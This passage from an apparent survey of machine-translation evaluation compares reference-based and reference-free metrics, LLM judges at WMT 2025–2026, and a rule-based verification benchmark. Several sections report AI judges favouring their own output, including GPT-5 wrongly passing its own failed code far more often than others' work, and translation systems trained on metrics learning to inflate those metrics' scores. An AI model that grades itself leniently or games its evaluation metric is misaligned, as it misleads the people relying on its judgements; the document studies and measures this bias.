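A reference-free metric has no ceiling of this kind, and it may lose little accuracy. In the Czech experiment, the reference-free version of COMET had a correlation of 0.171. The version with a reference ranged from 0.172, with one ordinary reference, to 0.185, depending on whose translation it used.

These metrics have weaknesses too. Kanojia and colleagues tested three of them on WMT's 2025 human scores for seven language pairs. The metrics ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as annotators only 56% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That makes them too unreliable to judge any one segment, although their errors partly cancel over a whole test set.

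Worse, the metrics gave high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. When Kanojia and colleagues combined two of them to choose the best Kazakh translation of each document, 54 of the 198 chosen translations were in another language, nearly always Russian. A penalty based on automatic language identification removed the problem. A Kazakh reference would probably have exposed the problem too, since Russian text would score poorly even on a simple count of the characters it shares with the reference. References can still help more generally, as the results of WMT's 2025 contest for automatic scorers showed.

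Using both kinds of metric takes few resources, but combining their scores does not correct for a bad reference. Averaging the two leaves the violation rate unchanged because the reference-free score is the same whether the reference is clean or corrupted. Taking the lower of the two scores reduced violations in REBEAL, mainly by discarding the reference-based score in more than half of the segments.

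The gap between the two scores is more useful as a warning. It was larger for references with untranslated words or the wrong segment than for clean references in 85% to 88% of comparisons. An evaluator can have a person check the references with the largest gaps. This will not find every fault, because some faults hardly change the score.

### What a reference adds

The strongest reason to keep a reference is that its translator may have had information the metric lacks. Gain and colleagues give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." "His" could refer to either man, and some translations have to specify which. If the translator had read an earlier paragraph in which Mohan submits a proposal, the reference contains the right answer, which is not available anywhere else to a metric given only this sentence. A translator who has watched the video or studied the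 client's glossary can add information in the same way.

If nothing in the document resolves the ambiguity, however, the reference contains only the translator's guess. A system that produced a different reading, or left the text ambiguous, would lose points for a correct translation. The evaluator therefore needs to know what material the translator saw.

Giving the context directly to the metric avoids this problem. In its contest for automatic metrics, WMT (2026) supplied whole documents, with screenshots and videos where they existed, and made references optional. It also labelled each reference as human, post-edited or machine-made. A metric that can use the documents and videos needs a reference less, but many common metrics process one segment at a time.

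Bilingual annotators can read the context for themselves, and showing them a reference may bias them. Toral pointed out that in WMT's 2019 German-to-English evaluation, where annotators saw a reference, the second human translation may have lost points only because its wording differed from the reference. That could have helped the best machine reach parity.

### When to use one

When two systems disagree on a point and one of them matches the reference, a metric that rewards closeness to the reference will favour the match, so it will be right exactly as often as the reference is right on such points. If a reference-free metric would be right more often, adding the reference makes the evaluation worse. A reference can therefore help despite containing many errors, provided that the systems make more. It can also be excellent overall and still do harm in the few places where the systems differ.

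An evaluator can use a small sample to test whether references help. The evaluator scores two leading candidates with a reference-based metric and a reference-free one, then randomly picks 50 segments where the metrics disagree about which candidate is better. Bilingual annotators, who see the full context but not the reference, choose the better translation of each segment. If they agree with the reference-based metric on 35 of the 50, the reference is helping, but if they agree with it on only 15, the reference is doing harm. A result near 25 is inconclusive, because chance typically moves the count by three or four, and it gives little reason to pay for more references.

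The test should cover each language pair and kind of text separately. In WMT's 2025 data, for example, a reference for Icelandic would have been more likely to pass than one for Russian speech. Even if it passes, a reference made from a candidate's output, or from an older version of the same system, should not help decide whether that candidate wins.

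## Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge can list a translation's errors and grade their severity, as an annotator would, as well as score the translation, whereas a trained metric such as CometKiwi returns only a score. Every team that entered the error-marking task in WMT's 2025 contest for automatic scorers used a language model (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

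The language models that judge translations best come from the same companies as the best translation systems, and are sometimes the same models, so they may miss the errors that those systems make.

### From a prompt to a score

The best-known procedure is GEMBA-MQM, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann published in 2023. It prompts GPT-4 to list errors in MQM style, then uses a formula to convert their severities into a score. Its 2025 successor, GEMBA v2, puts the whole document in the prompt and combines the scores from ten runs, because the model's answer varies between runs.

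*CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś et al., 2026) adapts GEMBA v2 for small models. Its prompt includes worked examples of segments with many errors, a few errors and none, to keep the model from inventing errors or missing real ones. For each error, the model copies the faulty words and the matching source words, then proposes a correction. It also gives a score from 0 to 100 and writes a corrected version of the whole segment.

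Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, split the evaluation into three prompts to one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. For fluency, they give the model only the translation and ask for the errors a strict proofreader would find. For accuracy, they add the source and ask only about meaning. For consistency, they give it the whole translated document and ask whether any name or term changes. They tell it to mark an error only if it is certain, and not to mark a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

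FACET grades each error from 1 (a slight change of wording) to 4 (unfaithful and potentially misleading). A program discards the mildest consistency errors and subtracts the remaining grades from zero. Errors graded 2, 1 and 3 therefore give a score of −6, and a translation with no errors scores 0.

Suppose the source is the train notice, *Der Nachtzug nach Wien fällt heute aus. Fahrgäste können ihre Tickets bis Freitag kostenlos umtauschen.* The translation reads "The night train to Vienna is delayed today. Passengers can exchange their tickets free of charge until Friday." An invented judgement on FACET's scale might look like this:

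| Marked words | Category | Severity | Judge's reason | Is the judge right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delayed | mistranslation | 4 | the source says the train is cancelled | yes |
| until Friday | mistranslation | 2 | the source means "by Friday" | no |

The score is −6, when it should be −4. The false mark does little harm here, because a correct translation with the same false mark would score −2 and still rank higher. But if two translations are both correct and only one contains "until Friday", the false mark alone determines which scores higher. This can happen more often as systems get stronger. False marks matter even more in a task that WMT added in 2026, in which programs must identify error-free segments, because FACET's rule classifies a perfect translation as faulty if even one mark survives.

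A program can remove some false marks. Guttmann and colleagues discarded any mark that quoted words that were not in the translation, and kept only the most severe of any duplicates. Depending on the language pair, these checks removed 37% to 50% of the marks from Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, but only 4% to 7% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The checks would not remove the mark on "until Friday", because those words appear in the translation.

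The judge can also give a score without listing errors or reasons. Garland and Berger (2026) tried six main prompting strategies in *Pterodactyl* and settled on this one, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Sending up to 20 segments per request, they scored WMT's 2026 test data with 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. Asking for only a score uses fewer tokens, but a developer who receives only a score can't check it or learn what to fix.

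### Comparing two translations

A judge can also compare two translations and choose the better one. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used this method to pick the best of eight translations of each text. They gave the model the source, translations A and B, and any special instructions for the translator, then asked which version was more accurate and natural. The model answered "A", "B" or "tie".

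Language models often favour a translation because of its position in the prompt. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and each translation's score is its total over all comparisons. If the judge picks whichever translation comes first, each one gets a win and a loss, which cancel out. The method needs 56 comparisons for eight translations, while scoring them separately needs only eight judgements.

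Wu and colleagues tested several judges against human scores from WMT 2025. For each language pair, they used about 200 texts, with eight randomly chosen translations of each. The table gives Kendall's τ between each judge's ranking and the human annotators' ranking, and how often the judge's verdict changed when the two translations being compared swapped places.

| Judge | τ, English–Chinese | τ, English–Russian | Verdicts that changed with the order |
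| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.224 | 0.306 | 14% and 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 18% and 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.167 | 0.224 | 31% and 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.100 | 0.157 | 51% and 48% |
| Best trained metric, scoring one translation at a time | 0.052 | 0.086 | – |

Newer models were much less sensitive to order, and letting them reason before answering made little difference. Even so, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the translation that annotators liked best in only 20% of the Chinese cases and 36% of the Russian ones, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

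No language model in the test scored translations one at a time, so these results don't show that comparing translations works better than scoring them separately. The advantage over the trained metrics could come from the models themselves. *Beyond Prompts*, which tested both methods, supports using comparisons to rank translations and separate judgements to list their faults.

### Results at WMT

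The 2025 contest tested 48 automatic scorers, including 12 language models that the organisers prompted for a score without a reference. Lavie and colleagues measured two abilities. The system-level figure shows how often a scorer and the annotators reach the same conclusion about which of two systems is better, with partial credit when one is less certain than the other. The segment-level figure shows how often they agree on the order of two translations of the same text, or agree that it is a tie. Averages over the 14 language pairs with references include:

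| Scorer | Method | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | language model, simple prompt | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, with reasoning | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | language model, simple prompt | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA v2 | GPT-4.1 mini, ten runs | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word meanings | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
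| chrF | shared character sequences | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET | trained metric | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | trained metric | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Language models were best at ranking systems, but chrF beat all of them on single segments. The contrast was clearest for Claude 4, whose errors on individual segments seem to have largely cancelled out when Lavie and colleagues averaged its scores over a whole test set.

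Ties are probably part of the problem. Guttmann and colleagues found that language models tend to reuse a few round scores. If a judge gives two translations 85 and the annotator preferred one of them, the judge counts as wrong, even if it would have chosen correctly when forced to pick one. GEMBA v2 combines ten runs, which produces finer scores. This may be why it did better on segments than GPT-4.1, despite using a smaller model.

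The trained metrics did unusually badly in 2025, and Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why. The texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied. Some competing systems had also used these metrics in training, and so had learned to produce translations that score highly on them. When the organisers left out systems likely to have done this, COMET's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the figures for chrF and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

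By 2026, language models led on single segments too. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reprints some of that year's results for eight language pairs:

| Scorer | Segment level | System level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, in an entry called gemba-poly | 0.510 | 0.884 |
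| CometKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Judges probably improved between 2025 and 2026, but perhaps less than the results suggest, because the test also changed. The 2026 segment-level figure is a correlation between differences in scores, so it rewards judging how much better one translation is than another, and it penalizes coarse scores less than the 2025 measure did. The human scores came from contrastive ESA for the first time. The references were post-edited or machine-made, which may have affected the scorers that depend on them. At system level, chrF was still only 0.034 behind the leader.

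### Small open models

Companies may not want to send confidential texts to an outside provider, so Guttmann and colleagues tested three open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. They used WMT's 2025 data for Czech–German, English–Italian and English–Ukrainian.

At system level, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 0.83 and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.82, close to GEMBA v2 (0.84) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.87). EuroLLM 9B scored 0.72, about the same as the trained metric MetricX-25 without a reference (0.71). A company would lose little by using Qwen or Gemma to rank systems. But a larger model isn't always as good, since the entry based on Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse than chrF in 2026.

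All three small models did worse on single segments than the large commercial models and the trained metrics. They were also poor at marking errors. Before filtering, Qwen marked more than nine errors per Czech–German translation on average, compared with between three and four for Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how closely their marks matched the annotators', as F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Judge, after filtering | Czech–German | English–Italian | English–Ukrainian |
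| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.2 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.4 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10.0 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 7.4 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Two human annotators scored only 30 to 37 against each other on these language pairs, so even a careful judge is unlikely to score near 100. Still, human annotators had marked only about 5% of the Ukrainian text that Gemini marked. A developer who uses such a judge to find faults should have a person check a sample of its marks before acting on them.

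### When the judge also sees a reference

A reference can help a judge that is better at the target language than the source language, or that lacks context. It can also lead the judge to compare the two translations and neglect the source. If the reference mistakenly has "Venice" instead of "Vienna", the judge might mark "Vienna" as an error in a correct translation.

TASER offers a partial test, because it entered the 2025 contest in two versions, both based on OpenAI's o3. On single segments, the version with references scored 0.549 and the version without them scored 0.499. But the first version also scored higher, 0.528 to 0.493, in the two language pairs that had no references. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in the prompt, and the references may account for only a small part of the gain.

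References made a larger difference when systems wrote in the wrong script. In the Serbian data, some systems used the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues again used F1 to measure how well scorers could identify translations with human scores below 10. TASER scored 56 with references and 23 without, probably because a Cyrillic reference shows which script the client wants. A second human annotator scored 86.

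Weak references did not seem to hurt TASER much. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the human reference had ranked first with pairs in which it had ranked low. The system-level figures for chrF, BLEU and similar scorers were 0.14 to 0.16 lower where the reference had ranked low. TASER with references was not among the ten scorers that fell most, so it fell by no more than 0.03. GPT-4.1, which had no reference, also fell by 0.03, so a drop that small may reflect only the different languages in the two groups.

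This is reassuring about one strong judge's rankings of systems, but a judge could still copy a reference's mistakes in individual segments. A cautious evaluator can have the judge list a translation's errors using only the source, then show it the reference and ask whether the list needs changing. A person should then check whatever the judge changed.

### Errors that the judge would make too

A language model used as a judge must interpret the source correctly to detect a mistranslation. If it would misinterpret a word when translating, it will probably accept the same error in someone else's translation.

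FACET gives an example of such a miss. A Czech article describes a *pilníkárna*, a workshop that made metal files. The German translation calls it a brush factory in the headline and a grinding shop in the text. With FACET's consistency prompt, the judge flagged the change of name, but with the accuracy prompt it missed that both names were wrong. If the translation had said "brush factory" throughout, the judge would not have flagged the term at all. Kim and colleagues did not ask GPT-4.1 mini to translate the article, so we don't know whether it would have made the same mistake.

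Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had used the wrong variety of the language, provides broader evidence. The second annotator had an F1 score of 98 at detecting translations with scores below 10, while GPT-4.1 had 84 and Claude 4 had 77. A scorer given only the source text, without the translation, reached 76, just one point below Claude 4. So many of the translations were bad that a program could do fairly well by rejecting everything.

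GPT-4.1 was also the best machine translator into Egyptian Arabic that year, which fits the idea that a model judges poorly where it translates poorly. But CometKiwi, which can't translate, matched its judging score of 84. A better test would collect errors that people have confirmed, have the judge translate the same passages, and compare how often it detects the errors it also made with how often it detects those it avoided.

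A judge's weaknesses can carry over into a model trained on its scores. When Kocmi and colleagues trained Cohere's North Small Translate, they used a language model's scores as the reward in one stage. Translations became more faithful overall but got worse in a few languages with little training data. The researchers blame this decline on the judge's weakness in those languages, and they had to add another stage of training to fix it.

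### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own translations, which is called self-preference. This can occur even if the prompt doesn't say who produced each translation, because a model may rate its own choice of words as especially natural.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own translations may really be better. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 suggested errors to annotators and also ranked its own translations first, but those translations may have been the best. The usual solution is to check whether other judges agree. Suppose judge A gives its own translations 90 and system C's translations 80, while judge B gives them 84 and 79. A's lead over C is 10 points according to A and 5 according to B, so A's self-preference is 5 points. We compare leads instead of raw scores because a judge that is generous to every system would raise both scores equally.

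The result depends on the choice of judge B. If B comes from the same developer as A, or was trained on A's output, it may share A's preferences and hide the bias. If B is weak in the target language, it may miss strengths in A's translations and make A look biased when A's judgment is correct. It is therefore better to use several unrelated judges and, for at least part of the test set, human scores.

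A model's bias toward its own output could have affected Wu and colleagues' WMT entry. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each produced eight translations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the final version from both sets. If it favored its own wording, the entry would contain more of its translations than it should. A third model could have made the choice, or at least checked a sample.

A related bias arises when developers train a system with one kind of judge and then evaluate it with the same kind. Kocmi and colleagues used GEMBA scores to select training data for North Small Translate, and GEMBA rated the system 7.1 points above Command A+, the model it builds on (83.6 to 76.5). XCOMET, on a different test set, rated it 0.4 points below Command A+ (80.6 to 81.0). The difference in test sets may explain part of the disagreement, and XCOMET may be the worse judge. But the GEMBA result alone can't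 show how much of the improvement a reader would notice. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

### Post-edited and from-scratch human translations

FACET's rankings for WMT 2026 contain a more puzzling preference. Human post-editing had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while from-scratch human translation averaged 13.3, behind many machines. The two averages cover different language pairs:

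| Language pair | Post-edited | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Czech–German | 1 | 15 |
| Czech–Vietnamese | 1 | 15 |
| English–Czech | 1 | – |
| Chinese–Japanese | 1 | – |
| English–German | 2 | – |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 2 | – |
| English–Icelandic | – | 8 |
| English–Estonian | – | 9 |
| English–Northern Sámi | – | 11 |
| English–Ladin | – | 15 |
| English–Ligurian | – | 20 |

The choice of languages can't fully explain the gap, because it was just as large in the two Czech pairs that had both kinds of translation.

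Kim and colleagues offered two explanations before the human scores came out. Post-edited translations may really be better, because someone has polished them, while a from-scratch translation may be closer to a first draft. Or the judge may be lenient in scoring translations that follow the source's structure, as post-edited machine output tends to, and penalise the freer choices of someone translating from scratch.

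The human scores fit the second explanation better. In the 2026 data that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, both kinds of human translation beat the same set of machine-made references by almost the same margin. Annotators therefore saw little difference in quality between the two, while FACET's scores differed greatly. But these results are pooled, and the two comparisons used different segments. Human scores for both versions of the same Czech texts would be a more direct test.

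Results from 2025 suggest the same for two of the other languages. Annotators ranked the human translations into Icelandic and Estonian first that year, while FACET ranked the 2026 human translations eighth and ninth. The systems improved between the two years, which may explain some of the drop. But two other LLM judges also gave the Icelandic human translation a low score in 2025.

A third possible explanation, which Kim and colleagues did not consider, is that transcript errors lowered FACET's scores for from-scratch translations. Much of the material came from videos, and FACET read only the automatic transcripts. If a transcript contained a wrong name and the translator heard the right one, FACET would count the right name as a mistranslation, while annotators, who could watch the video, would recognize it as a correction. A post-editor who started from a translation of the faulty transcript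 might keep more of its errors and so match what FACET had read. Comparing FACET's scores on speech and on ordinary text would test this. If from-scratch translations rank just as low on ordinary text, a preference for literal translation is the more likely cause.

### Whether the annotators are at fault

When a judge and the annotators disagree, the annotators may be wrong. In some language pairs, annotators agree with each other about where the errors are only slightly more than a program agrees with them. In the 2025 English–Japanese data, a second annotator's error marks had an F1 score of 12.0 against the first's, and the best program's had 10.1. Kocmi and colleagues found that training a model on human error marks barely helped it find errors, and they suspect that the marks were inconsistent. They switched to marks from a strong language model, which solves the inconsistency but teaches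 the trained model to miss the same errors as the strong one.

*Hy-MT3* compares the consistency of human and model judges more directly. Ten annotators with degrees or training in English each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and Tencent's judge scored each translation ten times. The standard deviation of a translation's scores averaged 15.6 points for the annotators and 3.3 for the judge. But this compares ten people with ten runs of one judge. Scores from ten different models would probably have varied more, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time also looks consistent.

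The Tencent team also checked how often the judge and ten annotators preferred the translation with the higher expert-revised score. The judge did so in 59.9% of cases and the annotators in 54.7% on average, although three annotators beat the judge. Because the experts had started from the annotators' own scores, the test probably favoured the annotators, which makes the judge's result more impressive. Still, both agreement rates are modest, and the result comes from the judge's developers.

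Careless annotation is therefore a good explanation for some disagreements, but it doesn't justify FACET's low ranks for from-scratch translation. When more careful annotators rechecked WMT's Russian and Serbian scores, the human translations came out better. If the 2026 annotators were careless in the same way, better annotation would probably place the from-scratch translations even further above where FACET put them.

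## Giving the judge a list of what to check

A judge can miss mistakes that it would make itself, and telling it to be strict doesn't help because that doesn't show it where they are. A person who has already found the difficulty can point it out. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark on this idea. Each example has one or more verification rules, which are written checks specific to that text that any acceptable translation must pass. A language model acting as a "verifier" reads the source, a translation and one rule, and answers only "pass" or "fail".

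### Two nurses and a men's record

One source text in the benchmark reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The English word "nurse" has no gender, but a Czech translator must choose one. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the usual word, *sestra*, which is feminine, although two people who share a men's record must be men. The example's contributor used *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. Under the rule for this example, a translation must not use *sestra* or a similar word for "nurse", because that would make the nurses women.

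Without the rule, a judge has to connect "men's" with "nurses" to reject Gemini's translation. Gemini didn't make that connection when translating, and a similar model may not make it when judging. With the rule, the judge only has to check which word the translation uses. Someone who knows no Czech could almost do this with a list of the forms of *sestra*.

Zouhar and colleagues call this privileged information, because only the judge has it. It makes checking easier than translating, so a model that couldn't have produced a correct translation can still recognise one. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found the same effect in question answering, where models that had answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately once they had the right one.

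*VISTA-Bench* tests how well models translate the text in photographs. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared separate criteria for each of its 2,228 images, so the judge doesn't need to see the photograph. When *Hy-MT3* used the benchmark, its judge worked only from text.

A reference translation is also privileged information, but it records one acceptable answer, while a good rule describes what all acceptable answers have in common. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar difference outside translation. Giving judges of news summaries the original article made their complaints more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that gain. In another experiment, stating the requirements reduced false alarms more than showing the judge the source or the question did.

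The extra information helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers in question-answering tests with different ones, and even strong judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had already learned. A rule that explains a new slang word could fail in the same way if the judge has learned a different meaning for the word.

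### How contributors built the benchmark

Contributors made submissions through a website from May to September 2026. A contributor enters a text, image, recording or video and writes a correct translation. The website shows translations from up to ten systems. The contributor writes rules to catch the mistakes in them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checks every translation, including the contributor's, against every rule. The website accepts a submission only if the contributor's translation passes all the rules and at most two of the systems' translations do. A second contributor, fluent in the languages involved, then checks that the mistakes matter and that an expert translator with the same input could avoid them.

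Contributors needed about ten attempts on average to find a valid example, and running the models cost about $0.12 per accepted example. The first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Most are short texts, averaging 19 words and 1.8 rules, and 73% are translations into English.

WMT also runs test suites, but their authors choose which difficulties to test in advance, while contributors to the new benchmark started from failures they had seen. Many of their examples involve metaphors, cultural references or words with several senses. In one French example, *mon pain* ("my bread") means "my crush". In an Italian one, the speaker asks how to say *formaggio* in English, and most systems translated the word, so the translated question contained its own answer. Some examples are closer to puzzles, such as translating an English sentence without vowels into a German one without vowels.

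### What the rules changed

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 systems on 911 of the text examples, chosen for difficulty, varied output and a balance of languages. Six language models served as verifiers. In a separate run, the same models served as ordinary LLM judges and scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing the rules. Twenty-two annotators also used contrastive ESA to score seven of the entries on a sample of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them.

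| Entry | Examples passed, by verifier | Score from ordinary LLM judges | Annotators without rules | Annotators with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human translation | 90–100% | 62–91 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 72–95 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 10–18% | 71–92 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 12–22% | 73–83 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 7–12% | 66–85 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
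| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3–10% | 66–82 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 48–67 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best system, but it passed only about 40% of the examples. The ordinary judges gave it between 72 and 95 points. A high score doesn't necessarily contradict a low pass rate, because a translation with one wrong word can deserve 80 points and still fail its rule. Annotators who hadn't seen the rules gave Gemini 77.0, which is within the judges' range. The judges' ranking is better evidence against them, because all six scored Gemini's translations above the human ones, which the annotators ranked first.

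The verifiers also agreed with one another more than the judges did. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two verifiers' rankings was 0.87, compared with 0.72 for two judges and 0.35 for two metrics. This shows that the choice of verifier matters little. It doesn't show that the verifiers are right, because they are all given the same rules and will tend to repeat any mistake in them.

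The comparison with annotators is more informative. The verifiers' rankings had an average correlation of 0.905 with the annotators' ranking, compared with 0.349 for the judges' rankings. Seven entries make 21 pairs, and each verifier disagreed with the annotators only on the order of Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which gives (20 − 1)/21 = 0.905. But the verifiers were almost certain to rank the human translation first, because an example entered the benchmark only if its human translation passed. Without that entry, the published scores give correlations of 0.87 for the verifiers and 0.60 for the judges, so the rules still help, but the advantage is about half as large.

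Self-preference shrank for five of the six models when they acted as verifiers instead of ordinary judges. Zouhar and colleagues measured it as the difference between the rank each model gave its own translations and the average rank the other models gave them, divided by the number of systems. Gemma 4's self-preference fell from 27.6% to 8.9%, and Qwen 3.7 Plus's fell from 9.7% to 4.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own translations slightly lower than the other models did in both roles. Some of the improvement may come from the simpler scale, because a pass-or-fail verdict leaves a model less room to favour its own wording than a score out of 100.

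Clear rules don't stop judges from favouring their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. In a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed work as that of unrelated models. This was an extreme case, and on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most models favoured themselves only slightly. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. An evaluator with good rules therefore still needs one or more verifiers unrelated to the model being judged.

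### Why models struggle to write the rules

If a list of checks helps so much, a model might write its own. Zouhar and colleagues tried this with language models as translators:

| What the translator received | Examples passed |
| --- | --- |
| The source only | 7.2% |
| Rules that the model wrote itself before translating | 12.9% |
| The contributor's rules | 89.8% |

To write a useful rule, a model has to predict its own mistakes. If it misses that the nurses are men, it won't write a rule about their gender. The researchers attribute the small gain from self-written rules to the extra reasoning.

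The rise to 90% has more than one cause. In the nurse example, the rule draws attention to a clue that the model overlooked. In the French example, it supplies the meaning of *mon pain*, which the model may never have learned. The experiment doesn't show how often each happened.

The ordinary judges noticed much of this improvement, raising their average score from 68.5 to 86.0 when the translators had the contributors' rules. Since they can detect at least some of these errors, it is harder to explain why they scored the human translations below Gemini's. They may have marked down the human wording, as FACET possibly did with from-scratch translations.

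A general checklist seems to add little, because a competent judge already takes completeness and accuracy into account. TransRubric, the judge in *Hy-MT3*, checks translations against a rubric with categories such as completeness, accuracy and terminology. On WMT's 2026 data, its average agreement with annotators was 0.832, compared with 0.830 for the same model without the rubric.

Models can still help with drafting if people supply the missing information. For *VISTA-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the criteria from source texts and reference translations that people had already checked, and people then reviewed the drafts. Zouhar and colleagues also had a model adapt 100 examples to five other target languages. Automatic checks kept 48% of the results, and human reviewers accepted 64% of those, or about 31% of the total. Examples with a difficult idiom in the source adapted well, but a rule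 about the correct Hindi word for a maternal uncle is irrelevant to a German translation.

### How far to trust the results

The near-perfect pass rate for human translation doesn't measure how well people translate. The person who wrote each translation also wrote its rules, and the website rejected any example whose human translation failed. For a fairer comparison, independent professionals who had not seen the rules would translate the same sources. Some of them might also write *sestra* or not know the slang.

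The human pass rates give a rough idea of how often verifiers are wrong. Of the six verifiers, only Gemini 3.1 Pro affected which translations were accepted, so the other five could reject some of them. Three of the five passed at least 99% of the human translations, but Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite passed 90.0% and GPT-5.4 Mini 91.3%. Since a reviewer had also approved these examples, most of the rejections were probably false alarms, which makes the two smaller models poor verifiers.

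The systems' pass rates are low partly because of how the examples were selected. If at most two of ten systems may pass each example, their average pass rate cannot exceed 20%, however good they are. The other 19 systems, whose translations the contributors never saw, also did badly. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a pass rate of 15% to 23%. The examples are therefore not hard only for the ten systems on the website, though some of the 19 are closely related to those ten. Newer systems will still have an advantage over the ten that contributors were trying to defeat.

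A pass is also weak evidence of how good the rest of the translation is. A Czech translation that said "two new doctors" would satisfy the nurse rule if it used a masculine word. Even the contributor's *zdravotníci* ("health workers") loses part of the meaning, since not all health workers are nurses. Zouhar and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test and warn against using it to estimate the quality a typical user gets.

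The annotators scored the human translations highest even without the rules, so the translations don't look good only to someone who knows the rules. Their lead over Gemini was only 4.4 points, and the researchers report no significance test, so it could be due to chance. Their lead over the other five systems was at least 17.7 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

When the annotators saw the rules, they raised the human translation's score by 9.4 points and lowered every system's by 9 to 13, so the human translation's lead over Gemini grew to 22.7. The rules may have helped the annotators notice errors they had missed and understand some odd-looking choices in the human translation. But the rules may also have led them to give more weight to the one difficulty the contributor cared about. To separate these effects, researchers could show another group of annotators rules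 that are true but unimportant. If the systems' scores fell just as much, the change would be due more to where the annotators directed their attention than to what they learned.

It also remains unclear how often the verdict on a single translation is right, because the comparison with annotators used only average scores.

### Writing a good rule

The contributors' guidelines ask for rules that cover one problem each and have a clear pass-or-fail answer. A rule should be specific enough to catch the mistake but accept any correct wording, which is harder than it sounds. Here are four attempts at a rule for the train notice, *Der Nachtzug nach Wien fällt heute aus*:

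| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The translation is accurate. | Tells the judge nothing new |
| The translation contains the word "cancelled". | Wrongly fails "will not run" |
| The translation does not contain the word "delayed". | Wrongly passes "is running late" |
| The translation makes clear that the train will not run today. | Passes both correct versions and fails both wrong ones |

One of the benchmark's own example rules has the fault in the second row. For an English text about papers for an academic conference, it requires the German word to be *Artikel* or *Paper*, not *Papier*. A verifier that applies this rule literally would reject *Beitrag*, another normal word for a conference paper. A safer rule would require a word that means a scholarly article and not the material.

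Lv and colleagues use a format that helps avoid this. Each criterion lists the meaning that a translation must convey, some acceptable ways to express it, and errors that it must not contain. For the second sentence of the train notice, the required meaning is that passengers can exchange their tickets free of charge up to Friday. Listing both "until Friday" and "by Friday" as acceptable would prevent a judge from marking either as an error.

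It is also better to ask whether the translation conveys the right meaning than whether it contains a particular fault. On a medical benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed more self-preference on criteria that described faults. Self-preference fell when the researchers discarded criteria that judges often disagreed on, so such disagreement is a sign that a criterion needs rewriting.

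Before using a rule, its author should test it on a few known mistakes and on correct translations by people who haven't read the rule. If it rejects a correct translation, it is probably too narrow. The author should also look for serious errors that it misses. "The night train to Venice is cancelled today" passes the last rule in the table, so either the destination needs its own rule or an ordinary judge or annotator has to check the rest of the translation. The rules must also stay hidden from the systems under test, since systems that could read them passed 90% of the examples.

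## Checking a judge against people who may be less accurate

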